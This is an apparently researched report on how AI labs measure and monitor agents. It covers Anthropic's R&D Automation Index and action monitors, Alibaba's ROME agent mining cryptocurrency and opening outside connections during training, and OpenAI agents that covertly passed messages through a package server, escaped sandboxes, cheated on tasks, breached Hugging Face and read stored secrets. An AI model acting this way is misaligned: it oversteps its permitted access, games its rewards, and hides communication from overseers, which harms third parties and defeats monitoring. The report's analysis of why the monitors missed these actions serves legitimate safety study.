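Chan and colleagues suggest building two classifiers, one to tag jobs submitted to the cluster and another to tag logs of internal agents and chats. In this example, the first would tag a training job and the second would tag the log of an agent writing code. Neither would show that the two belonged to the same piece of work unless the job carried an identifier for the agent's session.

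Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of the tasks that make up AI research, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Developers could use it to sort their internal AI usage logs into activities such as "writing experiment code" or "deciding what experiment to run next". This would make the agent's part of the job easier to describe and could make reports from different companies comparable, but it would not settle how to count the 640 hours of training.

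### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Compute is one way to measure what AI systems do in research, and another is to measure the work itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. The first measure is the R&D Automation Index, which Mint describes as a prototype.

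The index places work on a scale that Epoch AI developed, running from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it operates with no human involved. Three levels matter most for the results:

- At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, it would identify a problem, decide what needed doing, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

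AL3 and AL4 differ largely in how much direction a person gives. A researcher who tells Claude, Anthropic's model, which function to change and checks each edit is working at AL3. A researcher who asks it to find out why a training run has slowed down, and reads the answer the next morning, is closer to AL4.

Anthropic built the measurement from internal work records, including Slack messages and documentation, and used its own models to rate the work. It found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, including about two-thirds of the total at AL3. No area it measured had reached AL5.

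A rise this steep is unlikely to be noise, but its exact size depends on how one divides the work. A team might have nine small coding tasks and one research project that takes up most of its time. If Claude leads only the coding tasks, it leads 90% of the tasks but perhaps a fifth of the work by hours. It may also lead very little of the work that determines whether the next model succeeds.

The source material could also bias the result, because an agent writes down nearly everything it does, while a researcher may solve a problem on a walk and post one line about it in Slack. Chan and colleagues note a similar weakness in time-tracking software, which cannot record thinking done away from a screen.

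Anthropic acknowledges some of these limits. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists among its caveats the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI produced. A model might overrate another model's role, or accept an agent's confident summary of its own work without checking it. If Anthropic changed the rating model between February and August, that change could explain part of the increase. Anthropic could test both possibilities fairly easily by having staff rate a random sample of tasks by hand and using the August model to re-rate the February records.

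Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar figures regularly with a public method, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. This would allow comparisons, but each company would still rate itself. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company could also have reasons to overstate it, since a model that leads research is an attractive product. Anthropic says it plans to embed outside evaluators in the company to monitor such metrics.

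### Thirty thousand agents

According to the same disclosure, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The number is mainly useful as an indication of scale. It excludes agents on other platforms, and an agent waiting for a file to load counts the same as one supervising a hundred training experiments. Converting the number into compute would require knowing what each agent was running.

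Anthropic reports that every action on this platform passes through an online monitor before it takes effect (Mint). In August, the monitor analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. If all of the decisions came from this platform, each agent made one about every 80 seconds, around the clock.

A second system examines transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. Together, these figures imply that the system examines between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week, and that about one in every one to two million reaches a person.

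Anthropic can therefore say that a program examined each action on this platform. Whether anyone understood the actions depends almost entirely on how well the programs choose those 50 cases. A low rate of blocking offers little reassurance, because it could mean that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor often misses misbehavior.

### What a share of work leaves out

Even if the ratings were perfect, any measure of the fraction of work done by AI would face a deeper objection, which is that AI changes which work gets done. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised this problem before Anthropic published its index.

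Suppose people at a lab complete 100 research tasks a month. The lab then starts using AI agents and, because they cost little to run, has them do 35 extra checks a month that nobody would have done before. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but people still do the same 100 tasks, and the research may be only slightly faster. If agents instead lead a quarter of the tasks and those were the ones holding up everything else, progress could speed up by far more than a quarter.

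Some researchers would therefore rather measure speed directly, but this is also difficult. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research disputes Anthropic's earlier report of a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos model. Redwood estimates, with low confidence, that the model was worth about as much as having employees work 1.55 times as fast. It also says that well-informed Anthropic staff probably believe something closer to 1.5 than 4. The gap between these figures suggests that even people inside a lab can have trouble judging how much AI is helping them.

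The most thorough outside study so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and had extensive access to the company. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main finding is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

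METR's result makes it more credible that the rise in Anthropic's index reflects a real change in how research gets done. It does not confirm the 26%, because METR's result concerns the rate of progress and the 26% is a share of work. As the lab with 135 tasks shows, either can change without the other. Readers also cannot check the whole argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's remain significantly uncertain about what it means.

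## Alibaba's ROME agent and unauthorised use of training hardware

ROME is an open-source agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team trained to carry out coding and other computer tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report by Weixun Wang, XiaoXiao Xu and colleagues, describes how the agent began doing things nobody had requested, including mining cryptocurrency (running computations that can earn digital money) on hardware meant for training. The team learned of this from a firewall, which inspects network traffic and has no information about models. The case is valuable because few developers have explained how they traced a security alert to an agent. But the account is only about a page long, nobody outside the team appears to have confirmed it, and a later statement attributed to Alibaba conflicts with it.

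### How the team trained ROME

ROME is small by frontier standards, with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Its training used three pieces of software. ROCK runs the sandboxes, which are isolated environments where the agent executes commands. iFlow CLI assembles the model's input text at each step. ROLL carries out the reinforcement learning.

ROCK can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once and restrict each one's network access, and it keeps central logs. The team does not explain which restrictions were active during the incident or why they failed to prevent it.

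### What the firewall saw

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The alerts concerned attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team met urgently and treated the alerts as a conventional security incident, such as a misconfigured control on outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside.

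This was a sensible first guess, since the team could not tell from the firewall's records whether an employee, an intruder or a model had started the program that caused the violations. The violations then recurred intermittently across several runs, with no clear pattern in their timing, so the team investigated further.

People were therefore looking at records of the event before anyone understood it. The team gives no dates, so detection could have taken days or weeks.

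### What the training metrics missed

The team wrote that the first signal came "not from training curves but from production-grade security telemetry". The curves in *Let It Flow* show the size of the weight updates and the success rates on training and test tasks, none of which measures what an agent does besides its task.

ROME received a positive reward only if an attempt passed all the tests for its task, so starting a miner during the attempt would not have lowered the reward. Mining might slow the run by taking up chips, but the length of each training round already varied a great deal because a few long attempts could delay the others.

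The training software also discarded some attempts, for example when a tool failed or the agent kept making invalid calls, and immediately generated replacements. This keeps misleading scores out of training. But an investigator would also want to see the discarded attempts, and the team does not mention whether it kept them.

### Matching alerts to agents

To find the source, the team compared firewall timestamps with system telemetry and reinforcement learning records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. The model's logs for those episodes showed that the agent had initiated the steps that led to the traffic. In the most serious case, it opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside Alibaba's network.

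An example with invented numbers shows why the team needed all of these records. Suppose 20,000 sandboxes run on 400 machines, and each agent issues a command every 10 seconds. In the two seconds around an alert, the agents issue about 4,000 commands. Knowing which machine sent the traffic narrows these to about 10, which someone still has to read to find the one that caused the alert.

A match in time between an alert and an agent's command is weak evidence on its own, because on a busy machine some agent is nearly always running a command. The commands in the model's logs are much stronger evidence. They make it less likely that an intruder ran a miner on the servers without involving the model, because the model would not then have issued commands to start it.

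The logs would not rule out that the agent was following instructions hidden in material it read. The team built its tasks partly from public code in more than 20,000 repositories, and it later tested agents partly by using malicious files in repositories. The team reports that the task prompts contained no request for mining or the outside connection, but it does not say whether anyone searched the files for such instructions.

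### What the account leaves out

The team published no raw logs from the incident and did not report the number of alerts, the amount of compute diverted, how long the mining lasted, or whether it earned anything. Without these details, it is hard to judge how visible the mining should have been. For example, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs running for a month uses 720,000 GPU-hours. Mining on eight GPUs for six hours would take 48 GPU-hours, less than 0.01% of the total, and nobody would notice it in a monthly bill. Mining on 100 GPUs for a week would take 16,800 GPU-hours, or 2.3%, which a careful accountant might well question.

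It is also unclear which model did the mining. The passage refers only to "the agent", without naming a model or checkpoint, and appears in the part of *Let It Flow* about preparing training data. At that stage, the team also used stronger models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Anthropic's Claude, to produce examples for ROME to learn from, so some readers have suggested that one of these models was responsible. ROME seems more likely, because the team matched the alerts to reinforcement learning records and attributed the behaviour to reinforcement learning.

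The team also needs more support for its claim that the behaviours were "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. If training had encouraged them, later checkpoints should show them more often than earlier ones on the same tasks. The team reports no such comparison, and the violations followed no clear pattern over time, so they offer little evidence of a steady increase.

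The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) went further, interpreting the phrase to mean that the agent had apparently decided more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. This motive is possible, but the team presents no reasoning text from the agent that would establish it.

### Doubts and a conflicting reply

The Block dates the paper to December 2025, with a revision in January 2026. The passage attracted wide attention only in March, when Alexander Long, founder of the AI company Pluralis, posted it on X. The news coverage adds little independent evidence because it relies on the paper. Axios (*This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, 2026) and The Block asked Alibaba and the researchers for comment and received no immediate response. The OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in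 Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary and apparently draws on a news article.

Sceptical readers proposed other explanations, including that an employee had used the agent to mine cryptocurrency or that the team had made up the story. One reader ran the paper through an AI-text detector, which reportedly classified the passage about the incident as machine-written and most of the rest as human-written. Even if the detector was right, its result would be better evidence of who drafted the passage than of whether the events took place.

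An account on X called FutureLab2025 then posted an explanation that circulated as Alibaba's follow-up. It is unclear whether the account speaks for the paper's authors, and its version differs from theirs on several important points:

| Question | Technical report | Post on X |
|---|---|---|
| What was the agent's task? | Not given, but the prompts did not request mining | A security audit of unusual processor use on a server |
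| What did the agent do? | Probed the internal network, connected to an outside computer and mined on GPUs | Simulated a miner to create a suspicious process |
| Where did it happen? | Outside the bounds of the intended sandbox | Inside a strictly isolated sandbox, with no outside effects |
| How did staff find out? | By investigating repeated firewall alerts from several runs | Safety monitoring caught it immediately |

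If the post is accurate, the mining is less surprising, because the task had already pointed the model to suspicious programs. Creating an example of one would be a strange way to do an audit, but it would not suggest that the agent wanted money. But the post does not explain the outside connection or the probing of the internal network. The post and the technical report may describe different episodes, since the report covers several.

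The team could settle much of this by publishing the task, the model's identity and a redacted transcript for each episode. No outside group appears to have published an investigation of the logs, whereas METR and Redwood Research later reported on agents' behaviour in OpenAI's Hugging Face breach.

For now, it seems likely that an agent took unrequested actions that set off real alerts, because the team had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing incident and placing it deep in a technical paper. The extent of the mining and the reason for it are much less certain.

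### Other records that could have revealed the mining

ETV Bharat's *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026) emphasises that the team learned of the problem from the company's firewall rather than from the team's own monitoring tools. The firewall could detect only activity that crossed the network, so an unrequested computation that stayed on one machine would have caused no alert, though several other records might have revealed it.

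High GPU utilisation is normal during training, and the load on each chip changes often because ROLL moves GPUs between generating attempts and updating the weights. A miner running during a quiet period would raise utilisation, which staff looking for waste might see as an improvement. A better check would compare each chip's activity with the work ROLL had assigned to it at that moment, and flag any chip that was busy without assigned work for investigation.

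An operating system can list the programs running on a machine. On a server that only trains models, this list should be short and predictable, so an unfamiliar program using the GPUs would be easy to spot. This is harder in a sandbox, where agents legitimately start compilers, tests and programs they have just written. The team does not say whether the miner ran inside a sandbox or directly on a training server, so it is hard to judge how well this check would have worked.

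ROCK lets staff query the resources that any running sandbox is using. An agent fixing a small bug should not need hours of heavy computation, so a compute limit for each type of task could have caught a long mining session. It would also have produced false alarms on demanding work such as scientific computing.

**Transcripts** offered the most direct evidence. In one mode, a service inside ROCK intercepts every request from the agent to the model, with the full session history attached. A monitor there could have compared each command with the task. People could not do this by hand, because ROME trained on more than a million trajectories. At five minutes each, one reader would need about 40 working years to get through a million.

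When the team collected example trajectories, it already used software to check the transcripts for endless loops and for behaviour that did not match the purpose of the task. Human experts also inspected a sample, with safety among their criteria. The team used these checks to select good training data, not to raise alarms, and does not credit them with finding the incident. Reusing them as a monitor might have taken fairly little work, though the team would have had to run them during training and send suspicious cases to someone responsible.

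Checking the process list was probably the simplest way to catch a cryptocurrency miner on a dedicated training server. Someone would still have needed the transcript to establish that the agent had started it.

### The team's remedies

After identifying the agent as the source, the team reviewed the logs from its whole dataset for similar behaviour. The results could have shown how common the problem was, but the team published only the categories it used. "Safety and security" covers harmful actions, whether the agent starts them itself or follows malicious instructions. "Controllability" covers staying within the rules and limits people have set. "Trustworthiness" includes explaining actions faithfully and not manipulating logs.

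The team then created training data for all of these categories. It collected, bought and generated risky scenarios, and built a system that inserted them into ordinary tasks. In one example, a code-editing task subtly encourages the agent to change protected system files as a convenient shortcut. The team paired such tasks with model answers that avoid the unsafe action, for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

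Training of this kind may well reduce unsafe behaviour, but the team published no test of whether it did. Its evaluations of ROME measure coding, tool use and general agent tasks. A useful test would run the model on the original tasks many times, before and after the new training, and count its unrequested actions. The lack of such a test matters beyond the research cluster because the team has released ROME openly and deployed it in production.

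Axios reports that the researchers tightened the model's restrictions, and ETV Bharat reports that they hardened the sandboxes. According to Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026), alarms went off and ROME "was stopped". The team's own account describes none of these steps, although Alibaba may have taken them without publishing the details. The account also describes no new monitor for tool calls, so the team might again have to rely on the firewall to detect misbehaviour by a later model.

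## What OpenAI's monitoring showed before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI took about nine days to work out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had far more warning than the team behind ROME. Staff had noticed related behaviour in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, but they either let the work continue or restarted it within days. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a table of events timed to the minute (in UTC), so readers can measure the delays.

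### A package server that became a message board

OpenAI runs agents in sandboxes during reinforcement learning and evaluations, and it intended many of these sandboxes to have no internet access. Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from Artifactory, a server made by the company JFrog that OpenAI hosted inside its research network. Agents discovered that they could also leave files there for other agents to read, and they used the server to exchange messages, which OpenAI had not intended. They later found ways to reach the internet through it.

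The evaluation behind the breach, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without its product safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the breach, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale, played a smaller part.

### From a stray file to the first sighting

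The earliest trace is a file that an agent wrote to Artifactory on April 20. It meant little on its own, and OpenAI does not report that anyone looked at it then. When two OpenAI researchers, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, described the incident at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, they started with events in early May. OpenAI may have found the April file only after that talk, by searching further back.

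The message board grew out of broken training tasks. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but its sandbox had no internet access. It left a file on Artifactory during a failed attempt to get out. On May 12, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) quotes Wallace as saying that in one task the team "accidentally forgot to upload the file" the agent needed. The note effectively reported a bug, but no engineer received it. Over the following days, other agents found such notes and began to leave their own.

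On May 26, agents reached the internet through Artifactory for the first time. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told.

The technical report showed that some OpenAI staff saw the behaviour, but the people who could have stopped it did not learn what it meant. Observers who had relied on the Black Hat talk before the report came out gave a different account. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* described OpenAI as "completely oblivious" for most of the two months before the breach.

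### The alert on June 27

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses the video of the talk to date the start of the research model's training to June 11. The model had access to Artifactory and to the messages earlier models had left there. OpenAI designed the model to be highly persistent. In a post published the same week as its first disclosure, OpenAI described a persistent model that often kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox when earlier models would have stopped.

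On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many network addresses for services that respond. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

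This was probably the best chance to prevent the breach, which began 14 days later. A tool had recorded the event, and the people who investigated it had correctly identified the evaluation and the message board. They may not have known that agents had taken over Artifactory the day before, since the earliest evidence of the takeover that OpenAI describes is from July 5.

OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons for letting the run continue. One plausible explanation is that models attack software in ExploitGym, so its traffic looks hostile even when nothing is wrong. That would be a poor reason, because the agents were probing OpenAI's own network as well as their assigned targets. Staff could also have stopped the evaluation as a precaution and repeated it later, losing little more than time.

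### The outage and the restart

Late on July 4, load from the agents made Artifactory unavailable. Responders trying to restore it noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 on July 5. They found an unauthorised administrator account and concluded that someone or something had taken full control of Artifactory. Agents had held that control for nine days.

OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on July 6, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. It also preserved the old server's storage, which investigators could examine later. OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

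Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. It had closed the route agents had used to take over Artifactory, but the same evaluation still gave persistent agents tasks they could not solve. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the agents' message board only as a side effect. Responders had identified the board eight days before the July 5 incident, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, says that the leaders handling that incident were not aware of the board or of its significance.

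Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. By 16:01 that day they had a new message board.

### The breach and the link to OpenAI

On July 10, an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them on the message board. Agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on July 11 and first ran their own commands on one at 16:07 that day. By July 13, they had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

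Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI already had transcripts of agents carrying out the attack, but nobody had connected them with the news.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to the answer came at 12:03 on July 19 and concerned different activity. Agents were now moving through OpenAI's own research systems, and a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of accounts linked to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool. An intruder who could use them might be able to interfere with later alerts.

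On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Hugging Face's records contained the name of OpenAI's server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack by comparing its evidence with Hugging Face's. It might have done so sooner from its own records, since the agents had sent requests to Hugging Face through a server OpenAI controlled.

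In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is consistent with the July 19 alert, but the statement did not mention the message board or the warnings in May and June.

### The four questions and the delays

Some system recorded every important event, but OpenAI's answers to the later questions varied widely:

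| Event | Recorded? | Examined at the time? | Understood? | Acted on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stray file, April 20 | Yes | Apparently not | No | No |
| Messages and forbidden internet access, about May 26 | Yes | Yes, by an internal team | Unclear | No response reported |
| Port sweep, June 27 | Yes | Yes | Partly: staff identified the evaluation and the message board | No: staff advised that the run need not stop |
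| Outage and security incident, July 4–5 | Yes | Yes | Partly: staff found the takeover, but leaders did not know of the message board | Yes, but evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| Return to the internet, July 8 | Yes | Apparently not | No | No |
| Breach of Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Yes | By Hugging Face | By OpenAI only on July 20 | By Hugging Face first |
| Alert on OpenAI's systems, July 19 | Yes | Yes | Within about a day | Yes: OpenAI began stopping runs that afternoon |

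The detection delay for the message board depends on who counts as "someone responsible". The first message dates from May 12. An internal team saw the board about 14 days later, security responders identified it after 46 days, and the company as a whole had evidently understood its importance by July 20, after 69 days. Reporting only the shortest delay would make a developer appear to have found the problem fairly quickly.

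OpenAI recognised its agents' role in the breach about nine days after data was first taken from Hugging Face, and four days after Hugging Face published the news. It had opened a security incident 76 days after the first stray file, and it linked its agents to Hugging Face on day 91.

*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the failure as OpenAI seeing models escape in late May and letting the evaluation run. This combines two episodes a month apart. They need different remedies because the late-May observation apparently never reached the right people, while responders received the June alert but misjudged it.

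### Why the warnings did not add up

Many research jobs used the same credential for Artifactory, which must have made its access records less informative. If 500 jobs shared one account and that account wrote a suspicious file, an investigator who saw only the account name would have 500 possible sources. Separate credentials would identify the job. The shared credential also gave agents permission to write files, so they could build the first message board without exploiting any vulnerability, and a tool looking for forbidden access had nothing to flag. Still, responders traced the June alert to ExploitGym, so the shared credential cannot be the whole explanation.

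OpenAI says it had been monitoring the chains of thought of many frontier reinforcement learning runs and a large majority of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident. Those monitors were the best placed to spot the behaviour. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company prioritised the workloads it monitored because they could combine advanced capabilities with tools, sensitive systems and network access. OpenAI presumably considered the evaluations safer because it expected the sandboxes to isolate them.

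As with ROME, the clearest evidence was in the transcripts. Before leaving the first message, the agent wrote in its chain of thought that it could upload a note to communicate with others. Responders who saw only a port sweep had to work backwards from the machines involved.

The message board began during training, though, so missing coverage of evaluations does not explain everything. OODA Loop's *What Happened* stresses this and objects that the models kept training while they shared ways to cheat. If OpenAI was monitoring many of its frontier training runs, either these runs were not among them, the monitors missed the behaviour, or people did not respond to the alerts, and OpenAI has not said which.

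It was also unclear which team was responsible for the problem. Security staff look for intruders and compromised systems, while alignment staff study whether models pursue goals their developers did not intend. An agent that leaves notes for other agents may not have broken into anything, so a security team could reasonably decide there was little to fix. An alignment researcher might find the notes fascinating but not realise that they required an emergency response. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual safety or security categories, and it plans to specify which teams must respond and who can stop a run.

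Commercial pressure may have played a part too. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times summary of emails in which two employees told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates. The newspaper saw the emails, which makes the warning credible, but the claim that no extra security measures followed comes from the unnamed employees.

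Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains almost no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from employees. OpenAI's accompanying post does quote the models, but the public record still lacks the employees' reasoning, which matters more for understanding the June 27 decision. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had urged OpenAI in July to show "radical transparency" and release the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

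Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the technical report also omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from July 7 to 13, so the account of what staff saw in May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI itself.

### The checkpoint that was still running

Shutting down the research model exposed another gap in OpenAI's records. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using the model's family had stopped, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and inference related to the research model and models derived from it. But on July 29, staff found another checkpoint from the same family still in use and shut it down.

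OpenAI describes the checkpoint as "low-traffic", which suggests that few people or programs were using it. OpenAI gives no evidence that the checkpoint did anything harmful in those six days. But responders cannot be sure they have stopped a model unless they can list every copy of it. Staff might not spot a lightly used model in records of chip use, so they would need an inventory that links each checkpoint to the run that produced it, any models derived from it and every service where it is running.

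The accuracy of public statements can also depend on that inventory. On July 28, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and restricted access to it. That may have been true of the prototype itself, but a day later the company discovered that a closely related system was still running.

### What OpenAI found when it searched its training records

After the breach, OpenAI used language models to search the transcripts of past training and evaluation runs, and says it reviewed millions of them. At Black Hat, its researchers said the wider investigation covered more than 7 billion logs. Experts told Fortune in early August that they estimated the investigation's computing cost at $4 million to $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026), but OpenAI has not confirmed a figure.

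The search found several kinds of unintended behaviour that had grown more common or more serious during training:

- Cheating rose over the runs that contributed to the research model. Most of it consisted of finding answers on public websites or in the history of a code project.
- In one of those runs, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for access outside their task, especially when the tools they expected were missing or broken.
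- Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at a roughly constant rate in one run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a positive reward. OpenAI's review also compares stages of training, which Alibaba's team did not do for ROME. This comparison considerably strengthens OpenAI's case that training encouraged the behaviour.

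OpenAI charts the probing for only part of one run, so readers cannot tell how typical it was. Before running these searches, the company also improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in July. This might have made the monitor better at recognising late forms of misbehaviour than early ones, which would make the rise look steeper than it was. Human labels for a random sample of transcripts from each stage would show how much this matters.

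Another useful signal was already present in the test scores. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them, or 22%. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

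A task with no successes so far may still be possible, but the lack of success is a reason to check its transcripts. OpenAI could have sampled more transcripts from the 198 tasks without any new monitoring technology. It could have narrowed the search further by choosing agents with large reasoning budgets, because those agents were more likely to join the message board.

The scoring may also have encouraged cheating on these tasks. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors concluded that an agent received the same failing grade whether it admitted failure or the grader caught it cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays Fortune's reporting. An agent with no honest solution therefore could not lower its grade by trying to cheat. The same article says that companies now run tens of thousands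 of reinforcement learning exercises at once, which makes such flaws harder for staff to spot.

### Would the present monitors have caught it?

OpenAI claims that if its current chain-of-thought monitors had been running at the time, they would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the breach. The timing is plausible. Agents first took data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on July 11, so the page would have had to arrive by 04:38 on July 10. Several serious events happened before then:

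| Event after the evaluations resumed | Hours before the breach |
|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet | 77 |
| Agents set up a new message board | 61 |
| Agents run code in an outside customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform | 44 |
| Agents use a leaked credential to store files with another outside company | 34 |

A monitor that recognised even the last of these promptly would have met OpenAI's deadline with about ten hours to spare.

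It is harder to judge whether the monitor would have recognised them. OpenAI says it used what it learned from this incident to improve the monitor's recall, the share of real cases it detects, but does not make clear how far the current system depends on those improvements. If it does depend on them, testing it on the July transcripts is like giving students an exam they have already seen. The test is still worth running, since a monitor that failed it would be useless, but passing it is only weak evidence that the monitor would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

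OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate with its claim. A monitor could catch every dangerous transcript by flagging nearly every transcript, but the important alert would be lost among the rest. At Anthropic, only about one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person. With similar filtering at OpenAI, a warning on July 8 would have helped only if it had ranked near the top of the flagged transcripts.

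A fairer test would use the monitor as it stood before the investigation. OpenAI could run it on all transcripts from July 7 to 10, then publish the time of the first relevant alert and the number of other alerts. The company could also test the current monitor on later incidents that were not used to develop it.

A timely alert alone would not have been enough to prevent the breach. Staff had first noticed the behaviour about 46 days earlier, and the June 27 alert gave them 14 days' notice, far more than the monitor is meant to provide. OpenAI's new response rule may therefore matter more than its new monitors. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June 27 alert was genuine, so under this rule staff should have paused ExploitGym if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe.

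### What emerged after the report

OpenAI's review continued after August and found more activity that nobody had understood at the time. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that agents had used Securities and Exchange Commission sites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. OpenAI found no sign that they had entered accounts or obtained non-public information. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed by then was routine research on public web pages. These cases are much less serious than the Hugging Face breach, but they show how long it can take to search old records.

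One delay was longer than any in July. Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, without permission in June. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reports that OpenAI notified the government on September 10. That was at least ten weeks after the access, although OpenAI may have discovered it some time before reporting it. The company said that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

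The number of such incidents is in dispute. California has filed a civil suit accusing OpenAI of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its safety measures. According to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News, the suit alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 cases of losing control of agents during testing but made only 27 public. The two totals may rest on different definitions of an incident.

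Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found data on the open web about the agents' visits to government sites and told OpenAI about it. It also found that agents, apparently from OpenAI, had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. Transluce could not clearly establish whose agents were responsible for some of the other activity it found.

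## How METR and Redwood Research reconstructed the breach from transcripts

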